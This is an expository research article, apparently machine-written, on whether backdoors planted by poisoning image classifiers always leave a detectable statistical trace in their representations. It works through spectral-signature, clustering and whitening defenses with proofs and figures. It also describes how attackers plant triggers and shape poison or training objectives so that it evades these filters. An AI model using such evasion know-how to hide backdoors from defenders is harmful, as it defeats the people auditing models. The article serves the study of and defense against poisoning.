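# Do successful backdoors always leave a statistical trace in a model's representations?

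## What are backdoors, learned representations and statistical traces?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (2017), one of the early demonstrations, included a US street sign classifier that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Researchers soon noticed that the trained network's internal representations of the examples used to plant the backdoor are often separated from those of clean examples, and they developed several defenses that use this separation. Researchers still disagree about whether every successful backdoor must leave such a separation and whether a defender could find it.

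### How a few images plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took photographs of airplanes from this collection, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, changed the label to "bird" and added the results to the training set. A person might miss the pixel or mistake it for cloud. Each altered photograph is called a poisoned example. Airplane is the source class, which the image really belongs to, and bird is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict. A classifier trained on this data still recognises ordinary airplanes, but it tends to label an airplane with the grey pixel as a bird.

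The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. The rate was 74.2% with 250 poisoned airplanes and 89.8% with 500. A model trained on clean data classified only 1.2% of the same triggered airplanes as birds, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely differed, at 92.3% for both poisoned models and 92.7% for the clean one. A successful backdoor needs a trigger that works and a model that otherwise appears normal. The number of poisoned examples required depends heavily on the trigger and the classes. For some other combinations, Tran and colleagues achieved a success rate above 99% with 250 poisoned images.

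Poison rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. Tran and colleagues call 250 images a rate of 5% because they divide by the 5,000 clean bird images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), divides by the whole training set, which would make the same attack about 0.5%. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) stamped a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and gave all of those images one label. Their 1% is 500 images, twice as many as Tran and colleagues' 5%, and about 9% of the images that then carry the target label. For detection, the relevant rate is the share of poisoned examples among those a defender inspects together, usually all the examples with the target label. This share is commonly written as ε.

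### Three kinds of attacker

The grey-pixel attacker only poisons data. In the setting that Tran and colleagues assume, this attacker may know the network's architecture and training method, but someone else trains the network. The attacker therefore cannot directly control how the network arranges its internal activations, and can influence them only through the choice of examples. Some attackers cannot choose the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls their attacks "clean-label" and considers them more realistic, though they typically need more poisoned examples.

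An attacker who controls training can do far more than one who can only poison the data. In *BadNets*, a customer outsources training and gets back a backdoored network that scores well on the customer's own tests. An attacker in this position can also change the training objective to penalize differences between the network's internal representations of triggered and clean inputs. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) list half a dozen attacks of this kind in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, but set them aside to study what poisoned data alone can do.

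Other attackers edit the weights, the numbers set during training. They may tamper with a model file that others will download, or send malicious updates in federated learning, where many parties train one model together. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that need only a single flipped bit in the stored model. Such attacks may involve no poisoned training examples, in which case a defender can't find the backdoor by searching the training set.

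Much confusion comes from applying results from one of these settings to another. Even if an attacker who wrote the training objective can hide a backdoor, an attacker with 250 doctored photographs may not be able to.

### Representations, one label at a time

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for an image is the image's representation at that layer. Qi and colleagues use the list that the last layer takes as input to compute the label. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses an intermediate layer that outputs 4,096 numbers for each CIFAR-10 image. Each training image is then a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and the training set is a cloud of points. Defenders work with these clouds because the raw images vary too much. When Tran and colleagues ran their method directly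 on the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Defenders also inspect the examples of one label at a time, because the ten classes of CIFAR-10 differ from one another in so many ways that a few hundred poisoned images would be hard to notice in the pooled data. If an attacker has poisoned the label "bird", it contains 5,000 birds and 250 airplanes with a grey pixel, and the network uses different features to classify the two groups as "bird". *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) builds on this difference. A triggered input is assigned to the target class because of features of its source class together with the trigger. The method splits the last hidden layer's activations by label and clusters each label separately.

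The defender does not need to know the target class beforehand, because they can run the same inspection on each label in turn. This procedure is also applied beyond images. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses it on models that process source code, where the attacks it studied succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### The statistics of a cloud of points

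The mean of a cloud of points is the average of all its points. The variance in a given direction measures how far the cloud spreads that way. It is the average squared distance of the points from the mean, measured along that direction. The covariance matrix is a table from which one can calculate the variance in any direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the variance is largest, and its top eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.

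If the poisoned airplanes all lie to one side of the birds, they add variance in that direction. Tran and colleagues named this extra variance a spectral signature. Their filter scores each example by its squared distance from the centre along the top eigenvector and removes the highest-scoring ones.

This idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimation when some of the data is bad. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the problem as a game that starts with a set of points drawn from a well-behaved distribution. An adversary looks at the points and replaces up to a fraction ε of them with any others. The statistician sees only the result and has to estimate the mean of the original distribution. The average fails because a single point placed far enough away can move it by any amount, but for one-dimensional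 data the median solves the problem.

The problem is harder in many dimensions because even ordinary points lie far from the centre. In a round bell-shaped cloud with variance 1 in every direction, points in *d* dimensions typically lie about √*d* from the centre, which is 64 for a representation of 4,096 numbers. An adversary can place all the outliers at that distance and in the same direction from the centre, so that none is further out than a typical clean point. If they make up 1% of the data, they shift the average by about 0.64. Checking each point's distance won't reveal them, but measuring the variance in each direction will. The variance along their shared direction rises from 1 to more than 40, and the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix lines up with that direction.

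Diakonikolas and Kane stress that a robust estimator need not remove every outlier. Outliers scattered in random directions mostly cancel out, so the estimator can leave them in and still estimate the mean accurately. But a defender who uses these tools against backdoors wants to stop the trigger from working, and an accurate mean achieves that only if the examples that plant a backdoor necessarily shift the mean.

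### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that backdoors "leave a trace" may mean any of three things.

- *Separable given the labels*: someone who knows which examples are poisoned can draw a boundary between the two groups. "Labels" here means the tags "poisoned" and "clean", not class names such as "bird".
- *Detectable without labels*: a defender who does not have those tags can find the poisoned examples in the data at hand.
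- *Detectable from the model*: a defender can tell a backdoored model from a clean one by inspecting its weights or by querying it.

Even when poisoned and clean examples are well separated in a model's representations, a detector can flag mostly clean examples if the poisoned ones are rare. Suppose that along one direction, the clean bird images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned examples follow an identical curve centred 4 standard deviations away. Someone who knows which examples are poisoned can place a cut halfway between the two centres and misclassify only about 2.3% of each group. By most standards that is an excellent boundary, but with 5,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, it flags about 115 clean examples and about 49 poisoned ones, so seven in ten of the flagged images are clean.

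Moving the cutoff to 3 standard deviations from the clean centre would help, flagging about 7 clean examples and 42 of the 50 poisoned ones. But a defender can do this only if they already know which direction to look in, and finding it is the larger difficulty. The poisoned examples raise the variance along that direction from 1 to only about 1.16, compared with 40 in the earlier case. If the clean images vary more than that in some other direction, as real images easily might, the top eigenvector will point there instead. A defender who follows it without labels will then miss the poison, even though the two groups are separable given the labels.

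Hayase and colleagues tested a variant of the pixel attack in which half of the poisoned images carry one pixel and half another, while the attacker uses both pixels at test time. With 250 poisoned images, they plotted the target class along the two directions in which it varied most, and the poisoned points overlapped with the clean ones. The two groups separated when plotted on the plane that best distinguishes them, but choosing that plane requires knowing which points are poisoned. The data varied less on this plane, so a search for the direction of greatest variance missed it. When they first estimated what the clean data looks like and rescaled it to have equal variance in every direction, a step known as whitening, they removed all but 30 of the 250 poisoned images. Whether a backdoor is detectable without labels therefore always depends on the defender's method and amount of data.

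Neither of the other claims settles whether a backdoor can be detected from the model. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who hold the training data from those who hold only the model, and among the latter, some can read the weights while others can only send queries. A company that downloads a finished classifier has no training images of birds to examine, so it can't look for the poisoned ones, even though they might be obvious to whoever collected the data. Conversely, an attacker who edits the weights leaves no trace in the training data, but comparing the model with the original file would show the change.

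### The two positions

Some researchers expect a backdoor to leave a trace because training amplifies the signal from its trigger. A pixel that can determine the label by itself is very useful to a classifier, so training strengthens that signal, which separates the poisoned examples from the rest. Tran and colleagues described the resulting spectral signature as a property of all the backdoor attacks known in 2018. On this view, an attacker who wants to stay hidden would need to keep ordinary training from producing the signature. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that the original filter misses many attacks, but attribute this to how the signature was measured. They argue that it is commonly present in a direction where the clean data varies little, and that better estimates of the clean data's mean and covariance reveal it.

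Critics doubt that a trigger has any special mark to look for. Khaddaj and colleagues, including Mądry, who helped introduce spectral signatures, argue that without assumptions about how natural images are distributed, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like a hat that appears on many of the cats. If so, every defense must rely on some assumption, stated or not, and an attacker who learns it can try to violate it. The clustering and spectral defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in representation space. Qi and colleagues named this assumption latent separability and designed poisoned data to violate it. Critics can also argue that poisoned examples may be too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in a large dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues cite attacks on web-scale datasets that needed only about 100.

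## Why would controlling a prediction force a shift in the representation?

A network trained on clean data barely responds to one grey pixel in a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image. When the training data is poisoned, the network responds to that pixel far more strongly. This change is the basis of Tran and colleagues' argument for a detectable trace.

Training adjusts every layer to reduce errors on the training set. A poisoned airplane image is labelled "bird", but everything in it except the trigger pixel indicates "airplane", so only the pixel accounts for the label. The network must still recognise ordinary airplanes, so it can't fit the poisoned ones by blurring the difference between airplanes and birds. It could memorise them one by one, but then the pixel would have no effect on new airplanes and the attack would fail. So the network must turn a tiny difference in the pixels into a difference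 in the representation large enough to outweigh everything that makes the image look like an airplane. As the layers amplify the signal, the poisoned examples move further from the clean ones. If this is right, a subtler trigger doesn't help the attacker, because the network still has to amplify it.

Two of their results fit the argument. Adding poisoned airplanes to the bird class moved the mean of its representations by 6.2. If that run used 500 poisoned airplanes, as their plots did, the poisoned group's mean lay about 68 from the clean birds' mean, four times the birds' standard deviation in the direction where they varied most. The filter also worked best against the most effective backdoors. Of the eight attacks in their main results that used 250 poisoned images, it missed 57 images from the weakest, which put a grey pixel on airplanes, and none from the four that succeeded more than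 97% of the time.

Tran and colleagues offer amplification as an intuition, and these results come from a few networks. An argument closer to a proof is possible for the last layer of a classifier.

### What the last layer requires

In most image classifiers the last layer is linear. For each label *c* it holds a list of weights *w*₍c₎ and an offset *b*₍c₎, and the label's score for a representation *z* is *w*₍c₎·*z* + *b*₍c₎. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Let *s* be the source class, airplane, and *t* the target class, bird. A clean airplane scores higher as an airplane than as a bird, by a margin

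*m* = (*w*ₛ − *w*ₜ)·*z* + (*b*ₛ − *b*ₜ).

The trigger changes the representation from *z* to *z* + Δ. The bird score then overtakes the airplane score exactly when

(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)·Δ > *m*.

A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, so Δ must be longer than *m* / ‖*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ‖, which is the distance from the clean airplane's representation to the boundary between the two labels. Any trigger that changes the label must move the representation across that boundary, whether the attacker poisoned the data, wrote the training objective or edited the weights.

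However, Δ measures how far a poisoned airplane has moved from where the same airplane would lie without the pixel. A filter instead inspects the examples labelled "bird", so it compares poisoned airplanes with clean birds, both of which lie on the same side of the boundary. The condition guarantees a distance from the source class but does not guarantee one from the target class.

### A two-dimensional example

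Suppose a representation consists of only two numbers. Clean source examples scatter around (−4, 0) and clean target examples around (4, 0), both with variance 1 in every direction. The boundary is the vertical line where the first number is 0. The table gives three places where a trigger might put the poisoned examples.

| Poison lands at | Distance from source mean | Distance from target mean |
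|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 11.3 | 8 |
| (1, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0 |

The label depends only on the first number, so the classifier assigns all three points to the target class. Because the standard deviation is 1, the last column also gives the distance in standard deviations. Poison at (4, 8) lies far outside the clean target examples. Poison at (1, 0) is just across the boundary. If it scatters as the clean examples do, about 16% of it will land on the source side, so the short move makes the backdoor weaker.

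Poison at (4, 0) succeeds almost every time. If it also scatters like the clean target examples, even someone who knows which examples are poisoned can't draw a useful boundary between them and the clean ones. Poison at (1, 0) is easier to detect, even though it is closer to the source class. Distance from the source class is therefore a poor guide to whether a defender can detect the poison.

Real networks have many more directions that don't affect the prediction. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes 512 numbers for each image before its last layer. With ten labels, at most nine directions in that space affect which label scores highest, leaving 503 that don't. The last-layer condition doesn't restrict those 503 directions, so the poison may match the clean birds there or lie far from them, depending on what the network learned in training.

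### Why training might keep the groups apart

Qi and colleagues set out two explanations for the separation that researchers usually observe, and they describe both as heuristic.

One explanation is that the network learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, which overwhelms every ordinary feature of the image. In the two-dimensional example, such a signal might move the poisoned examples past the target class, for instance to (12, 0). But a shift of about 7.1 towards the target would be enough to flip 99.9% of the source examples, and would leave them, on average, slightly short of the target mean. This explanation therefore holds only if training produces a stronger signal than the attack requires.

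*Poison as a Cure* (2019) derives a strong signal in a network with three hidden neurons, two that respond to ordinary features and one that responds to the trigger. For the network to classify most poisoned training examples as the attacker wants, the trigger neuron's weight must be much larger than the other two neurons' weights. But the derivation starts by giving the trigger its own neuron, which comes close to assuming the separation. A large weight also doesn't imply a large shift, because the last-layer condition depends on their product. If the weight along some direction is ten times as large, a shift one tenth as long is enough.

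Theoretical work on linear models also suggests that stronger signals don't always make better backdoors. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept the test trigger fixed. Attack success rose with training strength up to a point, then fell. One likely reason is that a model needs less weight to fit a stronger trigger, so the fixed test trigger has less influence.

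They also proved, for models trained with squared error, that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction where the data varies least. Their models have no learned representation, so the result doesn't apply directly to deep networks. But it suggests that an effective trigger could work by causing a small shift in a direction where clean examples hardly vary. The top eigenvector might not reveal such a shift, though whitening could.

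Qi and colleagues' other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, labelling the poisoned examples from the trigger alone and using none of the features by which it recognises birds. Recognising birds and responding to the trigger are then two nearly unrelated tasks that share an output label, so there is no obvious reason for the network to represent their examples alike. The poisoned examples are therefore likely to land at a place such as (4, 8), where they get the bird label but are otherwise positioned unlike real birds.

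*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) supports part of this account. For each layer, it compares the representations of clean and poisoned examples with the average clean example of the target class. The gap between the two groups widened with depth up to the layer where the trigger took effect, and then the poisoned examples moved towards the target class. For the patch trigger from *BadNets*, the two groups looked similar in the last feature layer. The network processed them differently, but much of the difference had disappeared by the layer that Qi and colleagues analyse.

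### Neural collapse

The shortcut explanation depends on the network having no reason to merge the two groups. Long training may provide one. When training continues after a network fits all its training examples, the representations of each label's examples tend to gather around their mean. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Poisoned airplanes carry the label "bird", so a complete collapse would bring them to the same point as the clean birds, (4, 0), without any special effort from the attacker.

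In practice some spread remains, and a filter can still use it. Detection depends on how far the poison lies from the clean mean relative to the spread of the clean examples. If training shrinks the target class a hundredfold around its mean of (4, 0), poison at (4, 8) moves to (4, 0.08). The clean standard deviation also shrinks, from 1 to 0.01, so the poison is still 8 standard deviations away. Collapse hides the poison only if it reduces the distance between the poison and the clean mean faster than it shrinks the clean spread.

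*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) gives a reason to expect some structure to survive. It describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 with coarser labels that each covered several original classes. After the representations appeared to have collapsed, a clustering method could still reconstruct the original labels without using them. The finer structure persisted after 1,000 passes through the training data. A "bird" class that contains some airplanes is a similar mixture. However, these networks had no backdoor, and each hidden class made up a large share of its label, whereas poison may make up only a few percent.

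In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured neural collapse in backdoored networks. They expected backdoors to disrupt it, because collapse arranges the classes symmetrically while a backdoor singles out one of them. Their measure of spread within classes approaches zero as the classes collapse. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images, it rose from 0.16 in a clean network to 1.35 with 5% of the training set poisoned and 5.06 with 20% poisoned. They saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, the measure barely changed, at 0.89 in the clean network, 0.92 with 1% poisoned and 0.88 with 5% poisoned.

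These figures can't show whether poisoned examples merge with clean target examples. The measure averages over all classes, only one of which contains poison, and it doesn't separate poisoned from clean examples within that class. In the GTSRB network with 20% poison, an average of 17% of each class's training examples were closest to the mean of a class other than the one the network predicted. One poisoned class among 43 could not produce an average that high, so the clean classes must have collapsed less completely too.

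The poison rates are also very high for a study of hidden attacks. Gu and colleagues measure the rate over the whole training set, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per label, so a rate of 5% puts about 2,500 poisoned images in the target class. A defender who looked at that class would find five poisoned images for every clean one.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) comes closer to the relevant comparison. It reports distances between groups of images in the last feature layer of a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison. Without the trigger, the means of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 from the mean of the clean target class. With the trigger, they were 1.1 to 1.8 away, a reduction of roughly 70 to 80%. In a plot of the raw pixels for one of these classes, the triggered images were indistinguishable from clean images of the same class. The network had clearly amplified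 the trigger, as Tran and colleagues would predict, but the amplification moved the images close to the target class.

The triggered images didn't quite merge with the target class. Target-class images with the trigger had a mean 1.9 away from the clean target mean, even though they needed no shift to get the target label. Triggered images therefore seem to occupy a separate region near the target class. The triggered images from every class also had less spread than the clean ones, which may be another difference between the groups.

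A filter could use a gap of this size if clean target examples vary little in the direction of the gap. Granziol's figure for their spread, 2.2, combines all directions, so the measurements are compatible with either an obvious trace or a very faint one. If 64 directions shared that spread equally, the standard deviation in each would be about 0.28, and a gap of 1.4 would be about five standard deviations. If nearly all the spread lay along the gap, 1.4 would be less than one standard deviation.

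Granziol also uses neural collapse to support a theorem about backdoors that leave no spectral trace, where the trace is the curvature of the loss (the error that training minimises) as the input pixels change. The theorem also requires triggered test images to lie close to the poisoned training images. Neither neural collapse nor this closeness determines how far poisoned examples lie from clean birds.

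### Alternative triggers

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) say in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that they have proved backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, patterns that look different from the attacker's trigger but activate the same backdoor. If they are right, the backdoor is a lasting feature of the representation space and doesn't depend on one pattern of pixels. This might seem to support the view that every backdoor leaves a trace there.

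The paper offers an interpretation of how backdoors work, but no formally stated theorem. It defines a trigger as a small change to an input that makes the network predict the target label with high probability. It also assumes robustness, meaning that the network still predicts the target label after most small perturbations of a triggered image, and the correct label after most small perturbations of a clean image. It follows almost immediately that slightly altered versions of the trigger will also work, but not that very different patterns will.

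For those, Abad and colleagues look at the representation. They take images that the network classifies correctly, average their representations with and without the trigger, and call the difference a "backdoor direction". They assume that a successful trigger usually moves an image a substantial distance along this direction. In their experiments, moving along it raised the last layer's score for the target label much more than the other scores. Any other perturbation that moves an image the same way should therefore help to produce the target label, for the same reason as in the last-layer condition. They expect many perturbations to do this, because a network compresses a large space of images into a smaller space of representations. This is plausible, but their assumptions don't guarantee it.

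They also searched for alternative triggers by optimising small pixel changes to move images along the backdoor direction and produce the target label. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, this succeeded for 99.8% of images. But a standard adversarial attack that aimed only for the target label succeeded for 99.9% with the same limit on pixel changes. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that such an attack may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, so a high success rate alone can't show that the backdoor was responsible.

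The direction Abad and colleagues compute has the same limitation as Δ for a defender who filters training data. It runs from clean images to the same images with the trigger, so it measures displacement from the source. Their paper doesn't compare triggered images with clean images of the target class. Computing the direction also requires the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have.

In one of their experiments, they moved the representations of 100 clean images along the backdoor direction and recorded the network's predictions. The average probability of the target label was about 7% at the start, about 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual displacement and nearly 100% after all of it. The trigger therefore pushes images well past the boundary, but this need not be the excessive signal that Qi and colleagues describe, because poison that lands exactly on the target mean would also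 go well past the boundary. In the two-dimensional example, poison at (4, 0) crosses the boundary halfway through its displacement, and its backdoor direction is the direction from the source class to the target class. Abad and colleagues describe clean data as "thin" along their backdoor direction only after removing the images that belong to the target class, which suggests that ordinary target images may also lie far along it.

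## How large must the shift be before robust statistics can find it?

Tran and colleagues proved that their spectral filter works if the gap between the representations of the poisoned airplanes and the clean birds is large enough. The required gap depends on the share of examples that are poisoned and on how widely the representations spread.

### The condition for the spectral filter

Suppose a share ε of the examples labelled "bird" is poisoned. Let *C* be the covariance matrix of the clean birds, *P* that of the poisoned airplanes, and *g* the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. Unlike Δ in the last-layer condition, *g* could be zero even in a successful attack.

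In the mixed data, the overall mean lies a small way along *g*, at a distance of ε‖*g*‖ from the clean mean and (1−ε)‖*g*‖ from the poisoned mean. Each group adds variance through its own spread and through the distance of its mean from the overall mean. Weighted by the size of each group, the distances contribute (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)² times the squared gap, which simplifies to ε(1−ε). The covariance matrix of the mixture is therefore

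*M* = (1−ε)*C* + ε*P* + ε(1−ε)*gg*ᵀ.

The last term is the spectral signature. It adds ε(1−ε)(*g*·*u*)² to the variance in a direction *u*. This amount is largest when *u* points along *g* and zero when the two are perpendicular.

Now let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues' lemma says that if

‖*g*‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff along the top eigenvector separates the groups, with less than an ε share of each on the wrong side.

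The proof first shows that the top eigenvector, *v*, points roughly along *g*. The variance along *g* is at least ε(1−ε)‖*g*‖², and the variance along *v* must be at least as large, because *v* is the direction of greatest variance. The spread within the groups can account for at most σ² of it, so the gap must supply the rest:

ε(1−ε)(*g*·*v*)² ≥ ε(1−ε)‖*g*‖² − σ².

When the lemma's condition holds and ε is below one half, this makes (*g*·*v*)² at least two thirds of ‖*g*‖². So *v* is within about 35 degrees of *g*, and the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along *v*.

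The rest of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/*k*² of the points lie more than *k* standard deviations from their mean, whatever their distribution. A cutoff halfway between the means is at least σ/√ε from each, so at most an ε share of either group falls on the wrong side. The actual filter measures distance from the overall mean, which changes the constants slightly. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize them.

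With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, the lemma allows a cutoff to miss about 12 poisoned images and flag about 240 clean ones. In practice the defender doesn't know the right cutoff, so the filter takes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes one and a half times that many images, starting with the highest scores.

### How the requirement grows as poison gets rarer

The table applies the condition to 5,000 images with the same label.

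| Poison rate ε | Poisoned images | Gap that satisfies the lemma | Shift in the overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 7.7σ | 0.77σ |
| 5% | 250 | 11σ | 0.55σ |
| 1% | 50 | 24σ | 0.24σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | 77σ | 0.08σ |

At each of these gaps, the poison adds between 5.4σ² and 6σ² to the variance along *g*. When there are fewer poisoned examples, they have to lie further out to add the same amount. The table assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require more examples as the number of dimensions grows.

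These requirements are sufficient for detection but not necessary. At a poison rate of 5%, the cutoff is about 4.5 standard deviations from each mean. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 5% of the points to lie beyond that distance, but in a normal distribution fewer than one in 100,000 do. A filter may therefore work well even when the gap is much smaller than the table requires.

The lemma also takes the size of the gap as given. It doesn't involve training, the trigger or the attack success rate, so it can't show that a successful backdoor will produce a gap of any particular size. The size depends on where the poisoned examples fall in the network's representation space.

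### Did the original networks meet the condition?

Tran and colleagues don't report whether their own networks met the condition, but the statistics behind the earlier estimate for the birds allow a rough check. These include the shift in the class mean and the largest singular values of the representations, both for the bird class and for the cat class with poisoned images of cars. A singular value measures the total spread of the examples along one direction. Dividing it by the square root of the number of examples gives the standard deviation.

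Suppose, as before, that each class had 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, so that ε is 1/11.

| | Birds with airplanes | Cats with cars |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the class mean | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Implied gap (shift × 11) | 68 | 81 |
| Largest singular value, clean images | 1,194 | 1,017 |
| Implied σ (singular value ÷ √5,000) | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Gap in units of σ | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Gap that satisfies the lemma, in units of σ | 8.1 | 8.1 |

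Both gaps are well below the requirement, yet the filter worked. It missed 7 of the 500 airplanes and none of the cars in what are probably the same two attacks.

The calculation assumes 500 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues don't state the number beside these statistics, but their plots use 500, and they say that 250 was too few to establish these two backdoors reliably. The statistics also rule out 250, provided that the singular values are for the centred data and haven't been divided by the number of examples. With 250 airplanes, the gap would be 130, which alone would produce a singular value of about 2,000, but the reported value for the poisoned bird class is 1,613. With 500 airplanes, the gap alone would produce about 1,450, which is consistent with the reported value.

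The paper's text describes the singular values in this way, but a caption says they come from the covariance matrix. If so, they would already be variances, and the gaps would be only about 2.0σ and 2.5σ. The calculation also takes σ from the clean images alone. If the poisoned images spread more widely than the clean ones, σ would be larger and the gaps would fall further short.

The same statistics suggest that the filter worked anyway because the two means are far apart relative to the clean images' spread along the gap between them. With the airplanes included, the bird class's variance was at most about 473 in any direction. Along the gap, the distance between the means alone contributes about 384, so spread within the two groups can contribute at most 90. The clean birds' standard deviation in that direction is therefore at most about 10, compared with 16.9 in the direction where they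 vary most, which puts the means at least 6.9 clean standard deviations apart. For the cats, the figure is at least 7.5. The lemma doesn't reflect this smaller spread because its σ has to cover the direction of greatest spread.

Tran and colleagues also tested their filter with more varied clean examples. They merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and added cars carrying a trigger. The filter removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. This result is encouraging for the defender, but a mixture of cats and dogs may add most of its variance in directions that have little to do with the trigger.

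### When clean data varies more in another direction

The bird class was a favourable case because the poison added enough variance to stand out. Suppose instead that each representation has two numbers, and clean birds have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically. Poisoned airplanes make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but their mean is 8 units higher vertically.

Vertically, the groups are 8 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them would separate them almost perfectly. But the poison raises the vertical variance only from 1 to about 4, while the horizontal variance stays at 100. The top eigenvector therefore points horizontally, where the two groups look identical. The filter removes the images furthest to the left and right, which are no more likely than any others to be poisoned. The lemma does not cover this case, because with σ = 10 it requires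 a gap of 110.

Hayase and colleagues blamed this problem for the original filter's failure against most of the attacks they tried. Whitening corrects it by removing the difference in scale. If the defender knows the mean and covariance matrix *C* of the clean representations, they can subtract the mean from each representation and multiply the result by *C*^(−1/2). In the example, this divides the horizontal coordinate by 10 and leaves the vertical one unchanged. The horizontal and vertical variances become 1 and 4, so the top eigenvector now points directly toward the poison.

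The length of the gap after whitening is

ρ = √(*g*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*g*),

which measures the gap relative to how much the clean data varies in each direction. In the example, ρ is 8. Whitened clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, so any excess must come from the poison. With unlimited data, even a small excess would determine the top eigenvector.

### Estimating the clean data from a poisoned sample

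The defender doesn't know *C*, because the clean and poisoned examples are mixed together. Whitening with the covariance of the whole mixture would erase the signature. In the example, the measured vertical variance would be 4, so whitening would shrink the vertical coordinate until its variance was 1, and both directions would then have the same variance.

Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which assumes that the clean data follows a bell curve in many dimensions. For a bell curve, the variance in a direction determines how much the squared distances from the mean vary. A small, distant cluster makes them vary more. In the example, the squared vertical distances have about five times the variance that a bell curve with variance 4 would produce. The estimator searches for the quadratic function of the representation that shows the largest mismatch with the bell curve,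 removes the points with the most extreme values, and repeats until no large mismatch remains.

In theory, this estimator needs at least on the order of *d*²/ε² samples, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 5,000 images per label and 4,096 dimensions, the defender has far too little data. Hayase and colleagues therefore reduce each representation to the *k* directions in which the poisoned class varies most, then whiten what remains.

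If *k* is too small, it may exclude the direction that contains the signature, and whitening can't recover it. If *k* is too large, it includes directions where the clean data is far from bell-shaped, which spoils the estimate. One attack with 31 poisoned images required at least 85 directions, while another with 500 required no more than 55. Hayase and colleagues try many values and keep the one with the highest average outlier score. Across their attacks, this removed an average of 98% of the poison, compared with 77% when they fixed *k* at 20 and 87% at 100.

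The original filter scores examples using only the top eigenvector, but poison with several triggers can spread over several directions. The replacement score, called quantum entropy, combines all the directions and gives more weight to those with more variance after whitening.

To see how much the robust estimate contributed, they repeated the procedure without whitening, and again with the ordinary covariance of the mixture. The table shows how many poisoned images were removed in some of these runs. In every run, the filter could remove up to one and a half times as many images as the attacker had added.

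| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label, with corner patches | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

The attack with two wave patterns divides its trigger among the poisoned images, as the two-pixel attack did. With 125 poisoned images, neither of the simpler versions of the defense found any of them, while robust whitening found all but one. The clean-label attack was easier to detect, and ordinary whitening was enough.

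### A theorem for whitened data

Hayase and colleagues had a theorem about how accurately they could estimate the clean data, but none about how much poison their filter would catch. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) proved one in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In their federated setting, some clients train on poisoned examples, and each client sends the server the average representation of its examples with the target label. The server whitens these averages using a robust estimate and excludes the clients that look unusual. The theorem also applies outside federated learning, with individual examples in place of clients.

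It assumes that clean and poisoned representations each follow a bell curve. After whitening, the variance of the poison must be at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is less than 1, so the poison is less spread out than the clean data. For any chosen power *m*, the theorem requires the whitened gap to satisfy

ρ ≥ *c*√(log(1/ε) + ξ),

where *c* is a constant that depends only on *m*. If ε is small enough and the sample is large enough, then with probability 9/10 the filter reduces the share of poison from ε to at most a constant times ε*ᵐ*. With *m* = 3, for example, a poison rate of 10% falls to 0.1% times a constant.

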